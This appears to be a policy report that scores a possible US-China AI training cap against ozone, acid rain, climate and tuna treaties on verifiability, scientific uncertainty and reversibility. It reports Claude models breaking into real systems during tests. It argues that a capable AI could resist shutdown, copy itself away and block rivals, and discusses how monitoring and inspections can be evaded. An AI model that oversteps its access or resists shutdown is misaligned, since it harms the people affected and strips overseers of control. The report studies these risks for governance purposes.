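Acid rain also gets a 2, because anyone who knows how much coal a country burns can estimate its sulphur emissions. Ten million tonnes of coal containing 2 percent sulphur produce up to 400,000 tonnes of sulphur dioxide, since the gas weighs twice as much as the sulphur in it. European governments could compare such estimates with data from EMEP, a joint programme that had measured sulphur in air and rain since the late 1970s. EMEP also used weather records to model how much of each country's sulphur landed in every other country. Verification was weakest in the Eastern bloc, where East Germany made its environmental data secret in 1982. A coder who worries mainly about such countries could defend a 3.

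Climate change gets a 3 for verifiability. Rich countries submitted detailed inventories of their greenhouse gases every year, but the data were more than a year old. China's reporting requirements were much lighter. When governments met in Paris in December 2015, its latest official inventory was for 2005. A month earlier, news had spread that China had been burning up to 17 percent more coal a year than its statistics showed. NASA had launched a satellite to measure carbon dioxide in 2014, but its measurements couldn't reliably separate one country's emissions from another's.

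Bluefin tuna also gets a 3. From 2008, ICCAT required documents tracking the fish from boat to market, and larger vessels reported their positions by satellite. The positions didn't show what the vessels had caught. Many Mediterranean boats moved their catch alive into underwater cages, where the fish fattened for months before anyone weighed them. ICCAT's scientists could estimate the whole fleet's catch for 2007 because they knew roughly how many boats there were and what each could catch, but proving which country was responsible usually took an observer on the spot. A coder who thinks the fleet total is enough could give a 2.

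### What outsiders can see of AI

A cap on training is easiest to check when training depends on large physical objects. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think countries can probably see a lot of each other's frontier projects as long as training takes many thousands of advanced chips, but warn that this could change.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed proposal for checking such a cap. Its authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that wants a halt lasting possibly decades, so they have an interest in showing that verification can work. Even so, they say smaller data centres are harder to detect. Sites with the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips are hard to hide because of their size and electricity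 use, and intelligence agencies can probably find sites with about 10,000. Scher and colleagues are unsure about sites with 1,000, and they expect detection to become quite difficult below 100.

The evidence for the figure of 10,000 is thin. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of verification and enforcement methods, notes that the figure rests on a single analysis of public information. That analysis shows that sites of this size can be detected but doesn't establish the smallest detectable size. Researchers have also done little work on what happens when a government actively hides a site.

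A cap near the current frontier is much easier to check than a strict one. On the draft agreement's assumptions, an H100 performs about 10^15 useful training operations a second. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations, which would take 10,000 of these chips about 19 months and 100,000 of them about two months. A country that broke a cap at that level would need either a very large site or a long time, and both make discovery more likely. The draft sets its cap 500 times lower, at 10^24 operations. Much smaller sites could break that cap, so the draft would require every cluster of more than 16 H100s to be registered.

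Inspectors can also follow the chips from the factory. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, a single Dutch company makes the most advanced machines for printing them, and two or three companies dominate memory production. China's own chip industry is the main exception. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines ways to check where chips are after they leave the factory, who uses them and what for. Officials, exporters or accredited auditors could start these checks within about a year. Avellar and Grunewald designed them for American export controls and think they could also help monitor an international agreement. From these checks alone, Washington would learn a good deal about American chips in China but nothing about Huawei's chips, and Beijing would learn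 nothing.

### What a chip count misses

A data centre training a new model can look much like one answering customers' questions. Its electricity use and network traffic give clues, but Scher and colleagues expect inspectors would need physical access to be sure. This is the biggest difference from a CFC factory, where the product was the evidence.

Developers also keep finding ways to reach the same level of capability with less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls by a factor of three every year. At that rate, work that once took 10,000 chips would take about 370 after three years. Intelligence agencies could probably find 10,000 chips but might miss 370. Progress can also be sudden. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought roughly two years' worth of improvement at once. So a cap that is easy to check in its first year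 may be very hard to check in its fourth, even if nobody breaks it.

For this reason the draft also restricts research, and inspectors would have to check compliance by monitoring researchers. The authors estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier models. Inspectors could interview them and track where they work. This should make a large secret programme hard to run, but the authors accept that a handful of researchers with a new idea and ordinary computers could go unnoticed.

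The draft is already out of date on AI research done by AI. It says that checking what an existing model is being used for is much harder than checking for new training. In August 2025 this seemed tolerable because models couldn't yet do much to advance AI research, but by late 2026 they could. An inspector who confirms that no large training run is under way might therefore miss thousands of copies of an existing model working on better algorithms.

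### Inspectors in the building

The monitoring rules in the draft resemble those of nuclear treaties:

- Each country has 120 days to register its chip clusters and move them into declared sites, and must update the register at least every 90 days.
- A training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors who are physically present. Anything larger is banned.
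- Declared sites accept continuous checks, which can include cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and repeats of reported computations.
- If the inspectors can't tell what the chips are doing, the owner has to switch them off.
- Whistleblowers receive protection from retaliation and an offer of asylum.

Repeating computations is a strong check on declared work. Suppose a developer divides the record of a training run into many short segments and has falsified 1 percent of them. If inspectors pick 300 segments at random and run them again, they have a 95 percent chance of checking at least one false segment (1 − 0.99^300). But inspectors can only repeat work the developer has declared, so this check would miss a secret run at an undeclared site.

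Challenge inspections are supposed to fill this gap. A country that suspects a secret site can ask for one, and the host has to open the site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. However, the draft requires the consensus of an Executive Council that at first consists only of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the draft's stated model, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it, but no member has ever requested a challenge inspection. A refusal would look suspicious but wouldn't prove cheating, and it could cause months of delay, which is too long for an AI agreement.

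### Ready now, or in a few years

Experts disagree about whether verification has to wait for new technology. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that it doesn't, because inspectors who work beside laboratory and data centre staff, question them and examine the equipment could make an unapproved training run extremely difficult to hide. Martin and Kelly (2026) also argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can restrict frontier development in ways outsiders can verify and audit.

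Baker (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, is more cautious. The report finds that states could eventually use six largely independent approaches: one built into chips, two using separate devices attached to them, and three relying on people, such as whistleblower programmes. But many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested, and significant research remains. Even if each approach had only a 30 percent chance of detecting a violation, six fully independent approaches would together have an 88 percent chance (1 − 0.7^6). The combined chance would be lower in practice, because a government that can deceive one set of monitors can probably deceive others too.

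Harack, Trager and colleagues estimate in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that states could verify AI activity in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would need special verification hardware and a data centre that both sides trust. They would need the data centre to repeat the computations, because neither government would accept results from machines that the other controls. Scher and colleagues expected in 2025 that security features inside the chips would take another two to five years to develop, and that fitting them to existing chips could take one or two more.

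The newest assessment, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026), has both Chinese and Western authors. It describes three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Inspectors and audits would fit the first, cryptographic proofs the second, and devices in chips and data centres the third. According to the paper, the mechanisms vary in maturity, and finding arrangements both countries can accept will take further research, testing and work with governments and industry. It presents more ambitious approaches as something to prepare for more capable AI. This is much less confident than AI Frontiers, but it is encouraging that researchers from both sides could agree on what needs testing.

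Much of this disagreement is about how much access governments would allow. Inspectors with free access to every laboratory could probably find a large violation today. The technology is supposed to let them find it while seeing less. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites Baker's argument that, with certain preparations, the foreseeable problems would be reduced to a size that nuclear arms control managed successfully. Those preparations have hardly begun, although more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed the July letter. The Institute for Progress (IFP) in Washington recommends using the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

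The official talks have so far dealt with something easier, the channel for AI incidents. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, describe a proposal that covers incidents threatening national security. It relies on each government to report its own accidents. That could build habits of communication, but self-reporting doesn't replace outside verification, a point the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) makes about companies.

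### Showing enough without showing everything

An inspection that reveals enough to reassure a rival may also reveal secrets the rival can use. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that this is why arms control is so rare. A state will accept monitoring only if it reveals little that an enemy could use, but its partner will accept the agreement only if the monitoring reveals enough to show whether the state is cheating. Often no level of monitoring satisfies both. The fear of spying is reasonable, since American intelligence used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq in the 1990s to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government.

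Nuclear negotiators sometimes found ways to verify compliance with limited access. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors monitored certain former missile factories for up to 13 years without going inside. They could weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. This worked because a missile is large and has to leave through the gate, so the same method would not detect a trained model, which is a file.

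AI inspections can also reveal more than arms inspections. Counting missiles doesn't teach an inspector how to build a better one, but reading a laboratory's training code may teach them how to train a better model. Under the draft agreement, a developer has to report all its code and data for a monitored run. Inspectors may not take away any data, but they will remember what they learned. The draft's technical body also has to pass everything it learns to the United States and China without filtering it. The proposal acknowledges that verification could leak sensitive information. American companies have more to lose from leaks while they are ahead, which gives Washington a reason to resist the kind of access that would reassure it about China.

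Military sites are even harder to check. The draft allows more automatic checks and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive facilities, and acknowledges that this different treatment could seem unfair. These are also the sites each government would worry about most. *How to Catch a GPU* does not cover how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, and says that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may limit verification before technical ones do. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* likewise expects concerns about access, verification and security to make the official talks fragile.

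One way to ease the conflict is to check narrow claims, such as "this run used fewer than 10^26 operations", and reveal nothing else. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, in the newsletter amodo, calls this structured transparency and proposes combining it with intelligence and audits. In one version, which Lawfare explains, a developer runs an agreed program on its private data and shows the other side only the result and a cryptographic proof that it used the right program and data. Dong makes a similar case from the Chinese side in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University's security studies centre, and says that modern cryptography can already prove that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data.

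The idea is promising, but producing such a proof usually takes far more computing than the original task, a serious obstacle for a training run that already costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A proof about one run also doesn't show that there was no other run. Cryptography can therefore protect secrets at declared sites, but finding undeclared ones still depends on satellites, chip records and people. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also warns that published research on verification could guide evaders.

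### Scores for verifiability

| Problem | Score | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone | 2 | Production came from large, known factories, and trade and air measurements gave independent checks. |
| Acid rain | 2 | Fuel records and EMEP data allowed checks on reported emissions. |
| Climate change | 3 | Inventories came late, and China's were rare. |
| Bluefin tuna | 3 | Scientists could estimate the total catch, but tracing a violation to a country usually took observers on the spot. |
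| AI restraint | 3 (range 3 to 4) | Large data centres are visible, but only inspectors can tell what they are doing. |

AI gets a 3 because the case scored here is a cap on computation near the current frontier, where a serious violation would need a large site that inspectors with real access would probably find. The small number of companies and chip factories also helps, as the small number of producers did for ozone. A 2 would require outsiders to be able to recognise a violation from records alone, but they can't reliably tell training from other uses that way.

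A 4 is reasonable for someone who doubts that either government would open its military sites, or who expects better algorithms to quickly reduce the computation needed. It also suits an agreement that limits research as well as training, because inspectors would probably miss a few people with a good idea or a permitted model doing forbidden work.

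## Scoring uncertainty: do the parties agree on the danger and where it begins?

This score covers uncertainty about how much harm an uncontrolled AI system would do, how capable a system has to be before it can do that harm, and whether a slowdown would prevent it. Inspectors can tell a government whether its rival has stayed under a cap on training, but whether the cap is low enough to be safe depends on these three questions, which inspections can't answer. Doubts about what the rival is doing belong under verifiability.

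The anchors treat these three unknowns as equals, but they have very different effects on bargaining.

### A disaster at 150 chips

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports a game that 400 students played at the University of Magdeburg in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to 20 poker chips for a common pool, ten at 10 cents each and ten at €1 each. Every chip in the pool paid each member of the group 5 cents, but if the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, the players proposed a total for the group and each pledged a number of chips, though they could break their pledges. Nobody told them that the game was about climate change.

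Ten groups played this version, and ten groups played each of three others. In one, the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. In another, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. In the last, the players knew neither number. A spinning wheel determined the unknown numbers after everyone had bought their chips.

| What the players knew | Average pledge per player | Average group total | Groups that avoided the loss |
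|---|---|---|---|
| The threshold and the size of the loss | 14.7 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Only the threshold | 14.4 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Only the size of the loss | 15.8 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Neither | 15.5 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Not knowing the size of the loss made no significant difference to cooperation, but cooperation collapsed when players didn't know the threshold. Those players pledged slightly more than the others, but about four in five of them then bought fewer chips than they had pledged. Among players who knew the threshold, 98 percent kept their pledges. Of the 20 groups that didn't know the threshold, 16 bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding the loss. The other four each had a chance of between 7 and 20 percent, and none of them avoided it.

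### Why the threshold matters more than the damage

Suppose the threshold is 150 chips and nine of the ten players have each bought 15. The last player can buy the remaining 15 for €6. Buying none would save that money but lose 75 cents in ordinary benefits and €15 in the disaster, so even a selfish player buys the chips, and nobody has to enforce the agreement. Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* describes this as nature herself enforcing it. The result holds even when the size of the loss is uncertain, because the smallest possible loss, €10, is still more than the €6 saved.

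If the threshold is instead equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip in that range reduces the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to each player. With the 5 cents of ordinary benefit, a €1 chip is worth 20 cents to its buyer and €2 to the whole group. The group would do best to buy all 200, but each player does better by letting others pay, so the game is again a prisoner's dilemma.

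Whether cooperation holds depends on the width of the range. If the threshold lies somewhere in a range of w chips, a €1 chip in that range is worth 15/w + 0.05 euros to its buyer, which is more than it costs as long as w is below about 16. Scientists who could narrow the range to between 145 and 155 would therefore restore cooperation without finding the exact number. Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested a dividing line of this kind and found that behaviour changes sharply around it.

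*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews this research and notes that players cooperate more when they fear an uncertain threshold than when there is no threshold. Groups in the laboratory do worst when they don't know the odds, and the odds are usually unknown outside the laboratory.

Likewise, if both governments knew that any AI system above a certain level of capability would escape control, neither would want to build one, whatever the other did. But suppose each step forward has a 5 percent chance of disaster. With the payoffs used earlier, where winning is worth 10 and a disaster costs 90, a state that takes the step alone gains 5 on average, so it goes ahead. After twenty steps, the chance of disaster is 64 percent (1 − 0.95^20).

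Students playing once for a few euros are only a rough guide to how governments behave. The number of players also matters, because a chip is worth ten times as much to the group as to its buyer when there are ten players, but only twice as much when there are two. An unknown threshold should therefore do less damage to a deal between two countries. But no player in Magdeburg gained from another's loss, as the United States or China might.

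### What negotiators knew in the four precedents

Estimates of the danger to the ozone layer kept changing. The US National Academy of Sciences forecast in 1979 that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16 percent of the layer. It lowered the forecast to 5 to 9 percent in 1982 and to 2 to 4 percent in 1984. In 1985, British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica, which none of the models had predicted. Some researchers blamed CFCs, while others suspected unusual winds or the solar cycle. The negotiators of the Montreal Protocol therefore left the hole out of their discussions.

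The parties agreed that continued growth in CFC use would thin the ozone layer, and that using less would help. The models had no known threshold, so for ozone "where it begins" means the level of use at which losses become serious. The parties roughly agreed that growth was the problem, so ozone gets a 2, though a coder who thinks Europe and the United States were still too far apart on the safe level could give it a 3. The proof came just too late to count toward this score. In August and September 1987, research aircraft flying into the ozone hole found ozone disappearing where a chlorine compound from CFCs was plentiful. After the scientific panel's report of March 1988, ozone would score a 1.

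Acid rain scores a 3. It would have scored a 4 in the early 1970s, when Britain could still doubt that much of its sulphur reached Norway. By the early 1980s, every government had the same tables from EMEP's models, showing whose sulphur fell where. The tables settled what would reduce the fallout, but not how much harm it did. Britain's electricity board questioned whether sulphur was really killing the fish, and helped pay for a five-year study to find out. There was also no agreed figure for how much acid a lake or forest could take, so the 30 percent cut of 1985 was simply a round number. Governments only started mapping these limits, called critical loads, in the late 1980s, and first based a sulphur treaty on them in 1994.

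On climate change, governments shared an unusually strong source, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). They approve its summaries line by line, so by 2015 they had all accepted that humans were very probably the main cause of recent warming and that cutting emissions would limit it. The size of the danger was less certain. The IPCC expected a doubling of carbon dioxide to warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5 degrees Celsius, the same range an American panel gave in 1979.

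The negotiators also had a threshold, but scientists had not found it in nature. Barrett and Dannenberg (2013) recount that governments first agreed on 2 degrees in the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, which attributed the number to "the scientific view". Scientists held several views, however. Small island states thought 2 degrees was too high, and the Paris Agreement also mentions 1.5 degrees.

Climate change gets a 2 because the parties broadly agreed on the danger and the remedy. It loses a point for uncertainty about where the danger begins. The same uncertainty caused cooperation to fail among the students in Magdeburg, so the 2 probably understates the difficulty. Like those students, governments in Paris agreed on a target and then offered cuts too small to meet it, which would have led to about 3 degrees of warming.

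Bluefin gets a 2 as well. ICCAT's scientists produced one assessment for all the members, who by 2006 accepted that the stock was overfished and that smaller catches would help it. Nobody knew how close it was to collapse, partly because the fleets had concealed so much of their catch. In 2008 the scientists advised a quota of between 8,500 and 15,000 tonnes, and ICCAT adopted 22,000 for the following year. Uncertainty can't have been the main reason for choosing a quota so far above the top of the range.

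### How dangerous is frontier AI?

Experts disagree about AI much more than they did about CFCs in 1987. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared computing's highest prize for the research behind modern AI. Bengio and Hinton have warned that AI could wipe out humanity, while LeCun has dismissed the idea. Barnett and Scher consider extinction the default result of building superhuman AI soon, but acknowledge there may be no consensus for a halt.

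Surveys show the same spread. Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly bad. The median answer was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording, and 38 to 51 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more. These answers predate the systems and incidents of 2026.

More discussion might not bring the parties much closer to agreement on the danger. In a project that the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2024, sceptics and people worried about AI spent weeks examining each other's arguments. By the end, the worried group still put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 20 percent, and the sceptics put it at about 0.1 percent. The organisers also looked for events before 2030 that would narrow this gap, but even the best candidate would have closed only a small part of it.

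Opinions are closer on the models that exist now. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, as very low in February 2026 and low in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR, a Californian non-profit that tests frontier models, reviewed the August rating. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agree that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do much harm. They put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They call Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and aren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

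This was a fairly light review, based only on Anthropic's report, and Anthropic could have vetoed it. METR's reason for agreeing is also not very reassuring. If the models are safe because they are weak, the risk will rise as they improve, and it isn't clear that anyone's tests would show when that happens.

### Can anyone say where the danger begins?

AI companies do set thresholds. One of Anthropic's is based on how much AI speeds up AI research, and the company uses it as an early warning. In August it told the public that AI was making its research significantly faster but hadn't yet doubled the speed. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company was less certain in the private version of the report, which put the central estimate just under two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's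 indicators.

Nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) therefore finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, though it agrees that the catastrophic risk was low. A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), reports that much of the evidence has several plausible readings and that researchers at both organisations remain very uncertain about it. Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could help competitors, so a Chinese official would have very little evidence to check the 1.97 figure against.

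The evidence was even weaker in February. By then Anthropic's models had passed most of the company's tests of research ability, so it relied largely on a survey of 16 employees to conclude that the models couldn't yet automate research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the survey didn't adequately support this conclusion.

Even a perfect measurement wouldn't solve the problem seen in the Magdeburg game. A doubling of research speed is a line a company chose, much as governments chose the 2-degree limit. It can be a sensible place to stop and check, but nothing happens at a speedup of 2.0 times that doesn't happen at 1.9, so a government that doubts the line will be tempted to go slightly past it.

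Thresholds for specific abilities are easier to state. Two governments could agree that no company may release a model that can design a pathogen or break into a power grid unaided, and testers can check for such abilities. Loss of control is harder to test for, because it depends on what a model would do as well as what it can do. *Investigating models for misalignment*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tests of this as "still nascent". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that abilities and behaviour will change suddenly as models get larger. In that case a developer could pass the threshold between one test and the next.

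Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's investigation of the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, thinks it is too early to talk about verifying companies' safety claims. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, she says that the claims are too vague to prove or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. She finds it hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months, because nobody knows whether self-improving AI will suddenly become far more powerful.

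### Would slowing down work?

With CFCs, the parties knew that lower emissions meant less chlorine in the stratosphere. The effect of slowing AI is less certain, because a slowdown helps mainly if researchers use the time to learn how to control more capable systems, and nobody knows how long that will take. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* notes that researchers can't yet use experiments to fully explain why misaligned behaviour appears or to confidently prevent it.

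The proposed delays range from Anthropic's 14 days to the decades that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think may be necessary. Both groups take the danger seriously, but the delays they propose differ by a factor of several hundred.

### Experts or governments?

The anchors measure agreement among the parties, which are governments. The precedents support scoring governments' agreement rather than scientists'. Scientists' estimates of ozone loss varied widely in the 1980s, but governments reached an agreement anyway. ICCAT's members had a single scientific assessment but ignored it for years. Expert disagreement matters mostly because it lets each government choose the experts who suit it, as Britain did with acid rain.

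The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing AI has to an IPCC report. More than 100 experts contributed to its second edition, which came out in February 2026 with Bengio as chair. It describes expert opinion on loss of control as divided. China backed the second edition, but the United States, which had supported the first, did not. Governments don't negotiate the report's conclusions line by line, so backing it commits them to much less than approving an IPCC summary does.

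Neither government has said publicly, in the summit statements or elsewhere, how likely a catastrophe is, what kind of system could cause one, or how much slowing down would help. They may have told each other more in private.

### Would an accident settle the question?

Cotra writes that the incidents of 2026 helped persuade a number of researchers and industry leaders that AI development should slow down soon, though faster progress also contributed. A larger accident would not necessarily persuade everyone.

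But people can agree that something went wrong without agreeing on why. In July, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during three security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this to poor operational security, but also to the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, whose complaints are listed in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), says the company was less frank in a letter to Congress. By his account, Anthropic wrote that the incidents were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later backed away from that claim. If one company can give two explanations of its own accidents, two rival governments could easily disagree about an accident in a Chinese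 or American laboratory, and each could blame the other's carelessness and carry on with its own work.

The ozone hole, the usual example of a shock that settled an argument, did so only after aircraft had measured the chlorine, more than two years after the hole was discovered. The West German government changed its policy in response to dying forests before scientists understood the cause, and most of the forests survived. An accident can therefore make a government act, which may be all a negotiator needs, even if the facts remain in dispute.

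A small accident also reveals little about the threshold for a large one. Suppose that threshold is equally likely to be at any of 100 steps, and a developer has taken 50 of them safely. The chance that the next step crosses it has doubled from 1 percent to 2, yet many people would feel more confident about taking it.

### The five scores

| Problem | Size of the danger | Where it begins | What would reduce it | Score |
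|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Disputed | Roughly agreed | Agreed | 2 |
| Acid rain | Disputed | Unknown | Agreed | 3 |
| Climate change | Broadly agreed | Disputed | Agreed | 2 |
| Bluefin tuna | Broadly agreed | Unknown | Agreed | 2 |
| AI restraint | Disputed | Unknown | Disputed | 4 (range 3 to 4) |

AI gets a 4 because there is no public sign that the US and Chinese governments agree on any of the three points. Roughly speaking, anyone who accepts the danger also accepts that training less powerful systems would reduce it, so a careful reader could give AI a 3. But there is still dispute over whether a cap on training would reduce the danger much while algorithms keep improving.

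The uncertainty score could also fall faster than the others. EMEP lowered acid rain's score from 4 to 3 within a few years by giving hostile governments the same figures, which didn't require them to trust each other first.

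## Scoring reversibility: can mistakes and broken promises be undone?

Governments that don't know how dangerous an activity is will sometimes guess wrong, which matters less if they can correct the mistake later. They may need to reverse the harm, such as a thinner ozone layer, or the spread of the capability that causes it, as when more countries build CFC factories. They may also need to reverse a broken commitment, which means taking back the advantage the cheater gained. Each of these gets a sub-score, and the overall score is the worst of the three.

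The harm sub-score measures how long the harmful conditions would last after everyone stopped causing them. It also counts the permanent loss of a species or of a country's territory. Individual deaths, such as those from skin cancer, are left out because they can't be undone, so counting them would give every problem a 4.

### How far the precedents have recovered

The recoveries came after the years being scored, so they only serve as a check on what negotiators could have expected at the time.

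In 1987, scientists thought that CFC-12, one of the two main CFCs, stayed in the air for more than 100 years on average. With an average of 100 years, 61 percent of the gas remains after 50 years (e^−0.5), so negotiators had to expect recovery to take more than 50 years. The last full United Nations assessment, from 2022, gives a broadly similar timescale, with ozone returning to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic (WMO, *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*). These dates may change soon, since the next full report is due at the end of this year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

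The recovery is also uneven. The 2026 ozone hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years because of unusual weather, but NOAA (2026) reports that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had stayed at their 2000 levels. Ozone gets a 3 for reversibility of harm.

Acid rain also gets a 3, because the lakes have only partly recovered. Europe has cut its sulphur dioxide emissions by more than three quarters since 1980, and trout have returned to many Scandinavian lakes. But decades of acid washed calcium out of the soil, which regains it very slowly, and some rivers in southern Norway permanently lost their own strains of salmon. Negotiators in the early 1980s knew that limestone could make a lake less acidic, but that it had to be added repeatedly.

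Climate change gets a 4. The IPCC wrote in 2013 that 15 to 40 percent of the carbon dioxide emitted by 2100 would stay in the air for more than 1,000 years. Governments could in theory shorten this by removing the gas, though that couldn't bring back extinct species. A coder who expects removal on a huge scale could choose a 3.

Bluefin tuna gets a 2. In 2006, ICCAT's members planned for a 15-year recovery, which turned out to be about right. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Has Eastern Atlantic & Mediterranean Bluefin Tuna Recovered* (2017) found the eastern stock growing but not yet rebuilt. Fishing has stayed within sustainable levels since the early 2010s, according to OSPAR's *Status Assessment 2025* (2025), and *Ensuring the future of Atlantic bluefin tuna* (2026) describes the species as rebounding throughout its range. In November 2025, ICCAT raised the eastern quota for 2026 to 2028 by 19.3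 percent, to more than three times the 2010 level. By contrast, Canada closed its northern cod fishery in 1992 and ended the moratorium only in 2024, when the stock was still far smaller than before its collapse.

The spread of capability was easier to reverse in all four cases, because the harm came from large equipment. Acid rain gets a 1 because West Germany fitted scrubbers to most of its big power stations within about six years, and bluefin gets a 1 because governments can pay fishermen to scrap boats. Ozone gets a 2 because developing countries needed until 2010 to stop using CFCs, and climate change gets a 2 because a new coal plant can run for 40 years.

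Broken commitments get a 1 throughout. When a country catches too much tuna, ICCAT deducts the excess from its later quotas. Canada left the Kyoto Protocol in 2012, which saved it money but didn't give it a lasting lead over any other country.

### Models that anyone can copy

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights. DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released in January 2025, has 671 billion of them and takes up about 700 gigabytes. It fits on one hard drive, and copying it over a fast internet connection takes about an hour and a half. Once thousands of people have a copy, neither the developer nor any government can collect them all, and the developer can't switch them off. Users can also cheaply retrain a model to answer requests it was built to refuse.

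CFC users needed a constant supply, so closing the factories eventually ended the problem, but anyone who has downloaded an AI model can keep running it with only chips and electricity. A single server with eight advanced chips can run DeepSeek-R1, and even the strict draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let people keep clusters of up to 16 H100s outside monitored facilities.

Methods spread just as easily, sometimes even when their inventors keep them secret. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, but did not explain the training in detail. Four months later, DeepSeek published a method that gave similar results, and developers everywhere could use it.

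These models and methods would weaken a cap on training from the start. Scher and colleagues list DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 training operations and OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24, only four to five times their proposed cap. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, developers could match both models under the cap after 15 to 18 months. Scher and colleagues also expect that the next closest developer would catch up with the United States and China in a couple of years without enforcement in other countries.

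Another gap in the agreement being scored is that it limits training but doesn't stop companies from publishing weights they already have. The best open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones, so much of what the closed models can do when the limit takes effect could soon be free to download.

Governments can reduce the damage by controlling chips, fixing software that AI can break into, and screening orders for dangerous DNA. A 4 for spread still seems better than a 3, because a person designing a pathogen may need only one good model and a few chips. Someone who thinks a downloaded model is of little use without thousands of chips could give AI a 3.

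### Why loss of control might be permanent

Scher and colleagues think humanity could probably survive most large risks from AI, including wars and new biological weapons. They consider loss of control worse because it could be permanent.

People usually recover from a technical failure by noticing it, switching off the machine and fixing the fault. A sufficiently capable AI system could interfere at each step. Almost any goal gives it a reason to avoid being switched off, since it can't pursue the goal afterwards. It could copy itself to other computers before anyone reacted, and then prevent people from building a competing system. Some of the hardest safety problems may appear only in systems this capable, so researchers couldn't practise on failures they could survive.

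This argument requires a system that can outwit everyone trying to stop it. A weaker system might do a lot of damage and then be found and removed, as happens with computer worms, but even that can take a long time. The Conficker worm, which couldn't think or plan, infected millions of computers from 2008 onwards and was still on some of them a decade later. As far as is publicly known, people could still switch off the models involved in this year's accidents.

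The anchor refers to the worst *likely* outcome, and experts disagree about whether permanent loss of control is likely. Permanent loss of control counts here because it is the problem a limit would address. AI gets a 4 for harm, but a careful reader who expects people to regain control slowly or incompletely could choose a 3.

### How quickly could a party break out?

A country under a training limit still has its chips, data centres and researchers. If it leaves or breaks the agreement, it can start a larger training run as soon as it has enough chips. Breakout time is how long it would then need to gain a decisive advantage. The term comes from nuclear diplomacy, where it usually means the time a country needs to make enough material for one bomb. The 2015 nuclear deal was meant to lengthen Iran's breakout time from two or three months to at least a year.

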